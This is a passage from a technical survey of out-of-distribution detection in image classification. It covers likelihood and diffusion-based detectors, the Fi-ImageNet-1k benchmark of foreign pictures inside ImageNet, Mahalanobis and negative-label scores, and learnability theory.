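Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with a lossless compressor, which in effect serves as a density model for pictures in general. Their score is S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the size of the compressed picture and both terms are in bits per dimension. A higher score means the picture is more likely to be out of distribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dog picture needs 3.4 bits under the model and 5.0 after compression, while a house number needs 2.4 and 3.0. The scores are then −1.6 for the dog and −0.6 for the house number. The model gives the house number a higher likelihood, but not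 by as much as we would expect for such a simple picture, so the house number gets the higher score.

The table gives AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN.

| Pictures compared with the training set | Glow likelihood | Glow corrected | PixelCNN++ likelihood | PixelCNN++ corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
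| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the house-number result but helps much less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those of CIFAR-10. The last row should be 0.5, because those pictures are of a familiar kind. Glow's 0.618 means that the corrected score partly distinguishes training pictures from unseen ones of the same kind, so some of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 reflects that difference rather than novelty.

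*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder gives each picture a distribution over short codes and a decoder turns codes back into pictures. For each test picture, the method readjusts this distribution to make the picture as likely as possible, then uses the increase in log-likelihood as the score. Training has fitted the encoder to familiar pictures, so they gain little, while house numbers tend to gain more. The method requires a separate optimization for every input and doesn't carry over directly to flows, which have no encoder to readjust.

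Another repair uses a hierarchy of models, from pictures in general down to the familiar classes. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features* (Schirrmeister et al., 2020) compares a flow trained on the familiar pictures with one trained on a much larger and more varied collection. Both flows learn what photographs have in common, so the ratio of their likelihoods depends more on what distinguishes the familiar ones. This method requires a large, varied collection, and the ratio is not very informative for a novel picture that neither flow describes well.

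### Density depends on the units

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that low density is a poor definition of novelty even for a model without errors, because density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so a detector would flag 0.1 first. Recording u = x⁴ instead loses no information, but the density of u is 1/(2x²), which is 50 when x = 0.1 and 0.62 when x = 0.9, so the detector would flag 0.9 first. Images have the same problem, because the numerical scale for brightness is a convention.

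The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since changing coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. A detector also needs this ratio because, by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel are proportional to p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar). Plain likelihood uses only the denominator. The true numerator is unknown for a class that nobody anticipated, so the comparisons with a noisy model, a compressor or a broad collection each use a substitute. They work better when the substitute more closely matches the novel inputs that arrive.

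*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates this with familiar data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel data from a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. A Gaussian density model with variance 1 fits the familiar data best when its mean, μ, is 0. Its likelihood then ranks inputs by their distance from zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. As μ goes to minus infinity, the model fits the familiar data ever worse, but its ranking approaches one in which larger numbers are more novel. The AUROC rises to 0.921, the highest possible for this pair of distributions.

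The example depends on the novel data lying to the right. If they came from N(−2,1), the badly fitting model would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the correct one would still have 0.855. The example therefore shows only that improving the density model doesn't necessarily improve detection, not that a poor fit is an advantage in itself.

The same paper found this in experiments with real pictures. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in a network's feature space, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a trivial one. The likelihood of familiar pictures fell, but detection of classes outside ImageNet's list improved at every step. Among flows trained on celebrity faces, the worst-fitting models detected CIFAR-10 pictures poorly. Detection got better as the fit improved, but eventually declined as the fit improved further.

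Even a correct density can reflect distinctions that don't matter. The paper gives the example of a collection of pictures covering 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the pictures show dogs and each breed is equally common within its species, a given dog breed makes up 0.05% of the collection and a given cat breed 5%. A model that captures breeds accurately therefore rates every dog as 100 times less likely than any cat, which doesn't help it detect a donkey. Modeling only the difference between dogs and cats would work better, but the developer has to decide in advance which differences matter.

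### Detectors built on diffusion models

Diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, learn to remove noise from pictures and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) states that exact diffusion likelihoods have the same limitations as those of earlier models.

A common alternative is to add noise to a picture, let the model remove it, and flag the picture if the result is far from the original. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, which often reconstructed pictures of textures accurately although it had never trained on them. The model's training loss, used as a score, failed badly on textures but worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from another collection.

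In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) explain how a model's average error can be lower on novel pictures than on familiar ones. They split the difference in error into two parts. The first measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second measures how much harder the novel pictures are to denoise, even for a model trained on them. If the novel pictures are easier to denoise, the second part is negative and can outweigh the first.

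Suppose familiar pictures lie at −1 and +1 on some scale, and novel ones at 0. Under heavy noise, a picture gives little indication of which familiar position it came from, so the model predicts their average, close to 0. The squared error is then about 1 for familiar pictures and about 0 for novel ones, the reverse of the pattern the detector relies on. The model's uncertainty between −1 and +1 is still informative, because it tends to be slightly higher for noisy pictures that started at 0.

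*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this uncertainty. Many clean pictures are possible for a given noisy one, and EigenScore measures how widely they spread in the few directions of greatest variation. It estimates this spread by making small changes to the noisy input and measuring how the model's output responds. DUO instead measures the response in an intermediate layer and combines it with the reconstruction error. It sets the weights using only familiar pictures, and chooses the layer that responds most to rotated and flipped copies of them.

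The AUROC figures below come from Javid and colleagues' comparison. Each pair lists the familiar collection first, and the average covers all 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and celebrity faces.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 / faces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.538 | 0.464 | 0.701 |
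| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.484 | 0.584 |
| Diffusion likelihood with complexity correction | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.576 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.496 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.427 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.544 | 0.897 |

DUO nearly solves the original house-number case without labels. It is much weaker when the training pictures come from CIFAR-100, and it separates those pictures from celebrity faces little better than guessing. Fewer images are clearly unlike a training set with 100 varied classes, but faces are not an obviously difficult case.

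The results also depend on settings. Shoushtari and colleagues report an average of 0.869 for EigenScore, compared with 0.838 in the later table. Most of the difference comes from one pair, CIFAR-100 and faces, where they report 0.700. With one fixed choice of noise levels, they got 0.448 for that pair. They use a validation set to choose the number of noise levels and how to summarize the repeated noise draws at each level.

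The complexity correction, which raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers to 0.950, did not help here. But *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) used a different complexity correction and reports results comparable to those of the best generative detectors, so the failure may be specific to the version in the table.

Modeling learned representations instead of pixels doesn't remove the difficulty with CIFAR-100 either. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that one such density score, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, had an FPR@95 of 73% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on house numbers.

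*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) uses diffusion likelihood to detect a particular classifier's errors. The diffusion model receives the classifier's label along with the picture, so the likelihood can fall when the two don't match. In a test on CIFAR-10 with trucks as the novel class, the classifier was rarely confident in a wrong label. When it was, as with one truck, the likelihood was still much lower than for confident correct answers. This observation comes from example pictures, so it doesn't establish how many confident errors a likelihood threshold would catch.

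## Mislabeled ImageNet pictures as a test of near novelty

New classes that resemble known ones have been hard for every kind of detector so far, but estimates of the difficulty vary widely. For one strong ImageNet classifier, the best detector accepts 17% of the novel pictures in a carefully cleaned benchmark from 2023 and 65% of those in a benchmark from 2026. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) assembled the newer benchmark from 655 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers measure accuracy on the 50,000 pictures in this validation set.

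### Foreign pictures inside ImageNet

ImageNet's builders collected candidate pictures for each class with search queries, then had people check them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the checkers only had to validate one proposed label, not choose among the classes. A checker asked whether "weasel" fits a picture of a tayra, a Central and South American relative of the weasel, could easily say yes.

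Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had a trained team of seven relabel the whole validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 3.8% of the pictures contain no object from any ImageNet class. The team members were not experts on animal species, and they could mark a picture "uncertain".

Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 pictures that this team had not assigned to a class. Two annotators examined each one independently, using five kinds of evidence:

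- a description by GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, which could name something outside ImageNet's list
- a reverse image search, which sometimes found the original photograph and its caption
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that an image–text model ranked closest to the picture
- the classes that Volkov's team had often substituted for that original label

A picture counted as foreign only if the annotators could name what it showed and saw no object from any ImageNet class in it. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

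This left 655 pictures of 522 different things. Another 962 contained an ImageNet object, and the annotators could not decide about the remaining 980. Of the 474 pictures that Volkov's team had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 contained one. The verified pictures make up 1.3% of the validation set, well below the 3.8% that Volkov and colleagues report.

The annotators classified 358 of the pictures as close relatives of the original label. Besides the tayra, these include a black-footed cat labeled "lynx" and a diesel locomotive labeled "electric locomotive". The other 297 resemble their labels more loosely. They include a cloudy sky labeled "wool" and a pattern of hexagons labeled "honeycomb".

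### Measuring distance in feature space

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors that work on an already trained classifier, ten of which score a picture by its features. The best known of these is the Mahalanobis distance, which Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues. It treats each class as a cloud of training pictures in feature space and measures how far a new picture lies from the nearest cloud, relative to the clouds' spread.

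1. Average the features of each class's training pictures to get its mean, μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from every training picture's features, and compute the covariance Σ of what remains. All classes share this one matrix.
3. For a new picture with features φ(x), compute the distance to each class, and keep the smallest:

d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Suppose there are only two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture that differs from the class mean by 2 in the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. A picture that differs by only 1 in the second feature has a distance of 1²/0.25 = 4, because known pictures hardly vary in that feature.

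The relative Mahalanobis distance adjusts the plain distance to better detect near novelty. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training pictures, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian. Suppose an oddly lit photograph of a known dog is 10 from its class and 8 from the pooled data, while a clear photograph of an unknown breed is 9 from the nearest class and 3 from the pooled data. The plain distance ranks the known dog as more novel. The relative distances are 2 and 6, so the unknown breed now ranks as more novel. For Gaussians, subtracting distances amounts to taking a ratio of densities, so this is the same correction that Ren and colleagues applied to bacterial DNA.

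Müller and Hein found a different weakness in the Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that every class has the same spread. In many networks, however, the length of the feature vector varies strongly both between and within classes. In one such network, an image transformer called SwinV2, pictures with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Nearly blank images produce weak activations and therefore short vectors. In ten of 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as noise, the Mahalanobis distance accepted at least 10% of the images as familiar.

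They fix this by first dividing each feature vector by its length. With this change, SwinV2 passed all 17 tests. Its FPR@95 on NINCO, the cleaned benchmark from 2023, fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. A few networks whose feature lengths were already regular got slightly worse.

A nearest-neighbor score doesn't assume anything about the clouds' shape. It measures the distance from a new picture to its nearest neighbors among the training pictures, so the detector has to store and search the training features. The extra flexibility doesn't seem to help on ImageNet. Müller and Hein averaged FPR@95 over 44 classifiers and five novel sets, and got 52.7% for softmax confidence, 48.9% for nearest neighbors, 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance, 41.8% for the relative version and 34.9% for the normalized one. All these distances depend on features the network learned for telling its known classes apart.

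### Nearly two thirds of the foreign pictures pass

Rozumnyi and colleagues combined the 21 detectors with eight classifiers. The table gives FPR@95 on their 655 pictures for three of these. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. EVA-02 is a large transformer that was extensively pretrained, including on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come. DINOv3 was pretrained on 1.7 billion unlabeled pictures, and the researchers added only a final layer trained on ImageNet.

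| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.8% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.7% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Normalized Mahalanobis | 82.3% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative and normalized | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The lowest figure in the experiment is 64.4%, and 22 further classifiers did not improve on it. It is probably a little optimistic, because it is the best of 168 combinations and was chosen on the test pictures themselves. DINOv3 has about 260 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but its best result is only 16 points better. Replacing softmax confidence with the best of the other scores improves EVA-02's result by less than 6 points.

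The detector misses 64.4% of the 655 foreign pictures and catches the other 233. It also rejects 5% of the 48,365 familiar pictures, or about 2,400, so a reviewer would go through about ten false alarms for each foreign picture found.

Detection looks better when measured by AUROC. EVA-02 with the relative and normalized distance reaches an AUROC of 84.2%, but it accepts 65.0% of the foreign pictures at the usual threshold.

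### Benchmarks with known objects among the novel pictures

EVA-02 does far better on older benchmarks. For each set in the table below, Rozumnyi and colleagues used the best of the 21 detectors. The last column covers smaller samples. NINCO's makers drew 400 pictures from each older set and removed by hand every one that contained an ImageNet object.

| Novel pictures | Number | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
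|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 50,000 | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 10,000 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | – |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | – |

The plants are easy because they have little in common with most ImageNet classes. Differences between the full and cleaned sets come largely from contamination, meaning known objects among the supposedly novel pictures. A detector is right to accept a picture of a known object, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Of the 400 pictures drawn from the easy part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, only 151 remained after cleaning. Vaze and colleagues reported an AUROC of 78.7% for the maximum logit on that part, which therefore probably understates the method's performance.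 Across eleven older sets, cleaning lowered EVA-02's average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

Researchers had noticed such overlaps earlier in smaller collections. In *OpenOOD*, a standard suite of detection tests, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call a novel set near if it differs from the training data only in its classes, and far if its pictures also have an obviously different style. They use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as a near pair because both contain small photographs of everyday things but have different labels. TinyImageNet is another near set for both, but they first had to remove 1,207 of its pictures that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes and 2,502 that belonged to CIFAR-100 classes.

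*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which known objects get into an ImageNet test. A supposedly new category can overlap with a known one, as "hayfield" does with "hay", or a known object can appear in the picture, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. NINCO contains 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, all checked for both problems.

A third mistake is to include a class the network was trained on in the novel set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes finding this mistake in a test on scanned documents, where a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The detector switched off parts of a network's attention mechanism, recorded how the network's output changed, and computed a Mahalanobis distance from the changes. The test treated memos as the novel class, but the network had trained on memos, and they were also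 among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. The detector therefore ranked memos as more familiar than held-out documents of the other classes.

Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, and the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC of an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the network's features also rose, from 0.555 to 0.937, so the apparent failure had little to do with the original detector.

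Balachandran proposes a check for this mistake that requires no retraining. If the network has already learned the novel class, a simple classifier trained with labels to separate that class from the familiar ones should succeed almost perfectly, while detectors that see only familiar examples do badly. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm on 32 clean tests. It flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, the one with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one. Balachandran attributes that alarm to the pair's inherent difficulty. The two sets contain similar classes, such as pickup trucks and buses in CIFAR-100 and trucks and automobiles in CIFAR-10.

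### Naming what is not on the list

An image–text model gives a detector something that an ordinary classifier lacks, which is a way to describe novel classes in words. Such a model turns pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space, and matching pairs point in similar directions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector h(x) with the vector t of each class name:

a(x, t) = exp(h(x) · t / τ)

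Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature τ is 0.01. Dividing a(x, t) by its sum over all class names gives softmax probabilities, and the largest is the MCM score. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight image–text models with MCM and six other scores that use only the known names. Even with the best of the seven scores for each model, FPR@95 ranged from 71.8% to 87.0%.

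A method called NegLabel adds a list of negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. Its score is the share of the total similarity that goes to known names:

s(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / (Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, t̂_m))

Here t_c runs over the known names and t̂_m over the negative labels. A low score means the picture matches something other than the known names.

Suppose "weasel" is the only known name and "tayra" the only negative label. A picture of a tayra might have a cosine of 0.28 with "weasel" and 0.31 with "tayra". Its score is e²⁸ / (e²⁸ + e³¹) = 1 / (1 + e³), or 0.05. A picture of a real weasel might have the two cosines swapped, which gives a score of 0.95. But if the only negative label is "parliament", with a cosine of 0.12, the tayra's score is almost 1 and the detector accepts it as a weasel.

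The original method takes its negative labels from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps the words least similar to the names of the known classes, so few of them are likely to name a close relative of a known class. A later method, EOE, asks a language model for 500 plausible outlier categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4 to name 20 things per class that people could easily confuse with it in a photograph, such as "Dutch shepherd" for "German shepherd". The table gives FPR@95 for the best of the eight models (SigLIP2) and a small early one (CLIP-B/16), along with the average of all eight.

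| Negative labels | Number | SigLIP2 | CLIP-B/16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores | – | 71.8% | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| WordNet | 5,000 | 68.9% | 80.2% | 74.6% |
| EOE | 500 | 64.6% | 79.7% | 70.2% |
| Confusable names | about 19,600 | 51.3% | 73.4% | 58.6% |
| WordNet and confusable names | about 24,600 | 51.2% | 71.7% | 58.8% |
| True labels of the foreign pictures | 522 | 6.0% | 33.6% | 13.8% |

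On these pictures, the confusable names beat WordNet and EOE for every model, but WordNet did better on several sets with little resemblance to ImageNet. On the iNaturalist plants, the confusable names had an average FPR@95 of 40.4%, compared with 1.2% for WordNet. A developer choosing a list therefore needs some idea of what kinds of unfamiliar images to expect. Combining the lists worked best on NINCO (40.7%), though it made no real difference on the mislabeled pictures.

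A longer list of confusable names did not help either. Pooling ten runs of GPT-5.4 gave about 74 names per class and raised average FPR@95 to 60.9%. Each extra name may match a few more foreign pictures, but it can also match familiar ones and lower their scores.

### What the true labels add

SigLIP2 accepts only 39 of the 655 foreign pictures when its negative list is the 522 true labels. Its image features therefore distinguish a tayra from a weasel, and the detector failed before because "tayra" was not on its list. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary is the bottleneck.

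Results on other benchmarks support them. Averaged over the eight models, the FPR@95 with the true labels is 13.8% on these pictures, 17.0% on ImageNet-OOD, another cleaned set, and 22.9% on the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. With every name available, the mislabeled pictures are no harder than several older sets.

The 6% is a limit that is unreachable in practice, as Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge. The list contained the right name for every foreign picture and no names for anything else. A real list would need many thousands of names to cover the same things, and the pooled runs suggest that the extra names make the results worse. The annotators had also discarded every picture they couldn't name, so the remaining pictures suit a method that works by naming.

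Giving the model the true labels also changes the problem. Geng and colleagues call a class with a description but no examples an unknown known class, so this experiment contains no unknown unknown classes. It shows that image–text models can reject things that somebody thought to mention. The result doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers such as EVA-02, which can't use a list of names.

### Hard by selection

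Every picture in the set passed the original human check under a wrong label, and years later Volkov's team could not classify it either. Rozumnyi and colleagues consider this an advantage because it guarantees difficult pictures. But it also means that the 64.4% figure doesn't estimate how often a detector would miss an ordinary photograph of a new species or a new kind of machine.

Closeness to a known class explains only part of the difficulty. With MCM, the image–text models accepted on average 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the other mislabeled pictures, such as the sky labeled "wool", but only 60.9% of the pictures in NINCO. The way the mislabeled pictures were selected probably also makes them hard.

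Other benchmarks also use pictures chosen for their difficulty, but they have not stayed as difficult. ImageNet-O consists of pictures of new classes that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to known ones. EVA-02 has an FPR@95 of only 18.0% on that set. Pictures that fooled an older network are apparently easier for a newer one than pictures that fooled people.

The set's small size matters less. With 655 pictures, an FPR@95 of 65% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 69%. The hardest older set gave 48.2%, far below that range. Rozumnyi and colleagues also drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 pictures from each older benchmark, and the average results were within 0.13 points of those on the full sets. But the set is too small to rank the leading detectors, since the top two never differed by more than 2.8 points.

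A more basic objection is that these pictures are hardly novel, if "novel" means drawn from a different distribution than the training data, because they came through the same process as the rest of ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues value this shared process because a detector can't succeed by picking up a different camera or style, as it might with pictures from another source. But it also means that ImageNet's training set probably contains tayras labeled "weasel" too. A classifier may have learned to label tayras as weasels, and a detector fitted to its features would then treat them as familiar, much as Balachandran's detector did with memos. Volkov and colleagues relabeled only the validation set, so it is unclear how many such errors the training set contains.

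### What "novel" means for a model trained on the web

OpenOOD counts a picture as novel if its class is not on the label list. If a network was trained only on the listed classes, a novel picture also shows a kind of thing that was absent from its training data. But a model pretrained on the web may have been trained on pictures of classes outside the list. SigLIP2's training data very likely included tayras along with the word "tayra", since the list of true labels could not have worked so well without some such exposure.

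Pretraining helps detectors. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of classifiers, with one in each pair pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The pretrained one did better in every pair, by an average of 4.7 points. Gains on older benchmarks can look much larger. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, Müller and Hein's normalized distance had an average FPR@95 of 18.6% on a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 72.9% on the older ResNet-18. The architectures also differ, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

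Krumpl and colleagues warn that such gains may be inflated, because pretrained models may already have seen pictures like the supposedly novel ones. In Müller and Hein's comparison, one of the novel sets was TinyImageNet, whose pictures come from ImageNet. If a model has already seen similar pictures, the benchmark result is weak evidence of how it would handle things that were absent from the web when it trained. For many users this doesn't matter. Someone sorting animal photographs into a fixed list wants the model to reject a tayra, and it helps if the model already knows what tayras look like.

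One way to avoid the problem is to photograph things that rarely appear online. ICONIC-444 contains 3.1 million pictures of small objects, such as grains, nuts and shards of glass, photographed as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. Each picture shows a different object against the same blue background. Because the team handled one class at a time and cleaned the machine between classes, objects from known classes are unlikely to have been mixed into the novel ones.

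Krumpl and colleagues trained classifiers on four groups of foods, ranging from seven classes of almonds to 324 classes of many kinds, and tested 22 detectors. The best detector, GRAM, measures how strongly pairs of features are active together in each layer and compares this with values recorded on training pictures. At the usual threshold, which keeps 95% of pictures from the trained classes, GRAM accepted 35.7% of the near-novel pictures, which showed other foods. Softmax confidence accepted 68.8%. A food company can rarely afford to throw away 5% of its good product, so they also set the threshold to keep 99%, and GRAM then accepted 54.6% of the near-novel pictures.

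Some of its errors are easy to understand. On the almond task, with the threshold that keeps 95% of the almonds, it accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts. But it also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which no person would mistake for almonds.

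## What can be learned from familiar examples alone

A detector that mistakes cigarette butts for almonds might improve with more pictures of almonds or a better score. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method is certain to succeed from familiar examples alone, however many it gets, unless the developer can assume something about the novel inputs. The paper extends a 2022 conference paper.

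### The learning problem

In their setup, a learner sees n labeled examples from the familiar distribution and nothing else. It has to produce a rule h that gives every input one of the K known labels or the label "novel". A share α of the test inputs comes from a novel distribution and the rest from the familiar one. The learner knows neither α nor the novel distribution. The rule's risk is its average loss on this mixture:

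R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

If every error has a loss of 1, R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the share of novel inputs that the rule accepts.

Fang and colleagues call a combination of a familiar and a novel distribution a domain. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if there is one algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero, such that in every domain of the set

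E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n).

Here S is the training sample, A(S) is the rule the algorithm produces from it, and inf R(h) is the lowest risk that any available rule can reach. The algorithm only has to come close to that risk, so a task can be learnable even if every rule makes errors on it.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize cats and dogs, and 10% of the familiar pictures show dogs that look exactly like wolves. Half of the test pictures are novel. If all the novel pictures show teacups, the best rule accepts the wolf-like dogs and makes no errors. If they all show wolves instead, every 100 test pictures include 50 wolves and 5 wolf-like dogs, and the best rule rejects all 55, wrongly rejecting the five dogs.

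The training pictures come from the same distribution in both worlds, so any algorithm will on average reject the same share q of wolf-like pictures in both. Compared with the best rule, it makes 5q extra errors per 100 pictures in the world with teacups and 45(1 − q) in the world with wolves. At q = 0.9 both numbers are 4.5, and any other q makes one larger, no matter how many training pictures the algorithm has.

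Even a learner that knew wolves were the only novelty couldn't choose the best rule without knowing how common they are. If wolves make up 5% of test pictures, 100 pictures include on average 5 wolves and 9.5 wolf-like dogs, and the best rule accepts every wolf-like picture. At 50%, the best rule rejects them all. Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition for detection to be learnable. For every share α of novel inputs, the lowest risk on the mixture must equal (1 − α) times the lowest familiar risk plus α times the lowest novel risk. This means a single rule must handle familiar and novel inputs as well as two separate rules could. The condition fails when familiar and novel inputs overlap and each kind has a perfect rule of its own. Detection is therefore not learnable over the set of all domains for any nontrivial family of rules.

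Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, even though it does not depend on α. No single ranking is best for detecting both wolves and foxes, because a detector should give its lowest scores to wolf-like dogs in the first case and to fox-like dogs in the second.

Even when novel inputs never overlap with familiar ones, a finite sample leaves gaps between the training examples, and an input in a gap may be either familiar or novel without any difference in those examples. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable in this setting for families of rules that have a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in a family can split into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning in ordinary classification, and neural networks of a fixed size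 generally have one.

### When detection is learnable

The most useful exception is far novelty, where every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill the familiar region. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbor detector succeeds in this case if all inputs lie in a bounded, closed space and the known classes are learnable.

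When familiar and novel inputs don't overlap but have no such gap between them, neural networks can learn to detect novel inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition in principle. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of CIFAR size, and in the worst case a learner has to see most of the familiar ones before it can tell them from novel ones.

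Fang and colleagues also consider a developer who can narrow the familiar distribution to a finite number of candidates. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each candidate, a single rule can come as close as desired to both the lowest error on familiar inputs and the lowest error on novel ones, whichever possible novel distribution turns up. Wolf-like dogs violate this condition. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, but leave open whether near-novelty detection is feasible.

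### How many examples are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that part of the pessimism comes from how learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every domain in the set. Under non-uniform learnability, the number of examples needed may depend on the domain, though the algorithm must still eventually stop and return a good rule.

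Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over a stretch of the number line, and novel inputs are all more than 1 away from them. A learner that accepts an input only if it is within 1 of a familiar example will never accept a novel one. Its only errors are rejections of familiar inputs, so it can estimate its error rate from familiar data alone. If the stretch is 100 long, about 230 examples are enough for the learner to accept 99% of new familiar inputs. If the stretch is 10,000 long, it needs about 23,000. A developer who doesn't know the length can't fix a sample size in advance, but the learner can keep drawing examples until nearly all new ones are within 1 of earlier ones.

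The table gives their main results. "Bounded" means that the familiar inputs fit into a region of known size.

| Assumption | Learner decides when to stop | Sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known size τ | Possible | Possible if bounded |
| No overlap, and the familiar or the novel density is smooth | Possible | Possible if bounded |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
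| The same, and the familiar data have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even if bounded |

The smoothness result partly answers the open question about near novelty, because it doesn't require a gap between familiar and novel inputs. If the novel density changes only gradually and is zero at every familiar input, few novel inputs can lie very close to a training example, so the detector can safely accept a small ball around each one. If the familiar density is smooth instead, it must fall gradually toward the novel region, so the detector rejects few familiar inputs when it rejects areas where training examples are sparse.

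Accepting everything inside the smallest convex shape around the training examples can fail even when the familiar region is convex, such as a disk. If nearly all familiar inputs lie on the disk's rim, the shape around any finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so it misses almost every new familiar input. This problem disappears if the data have a density, because the rim then has zero probability.

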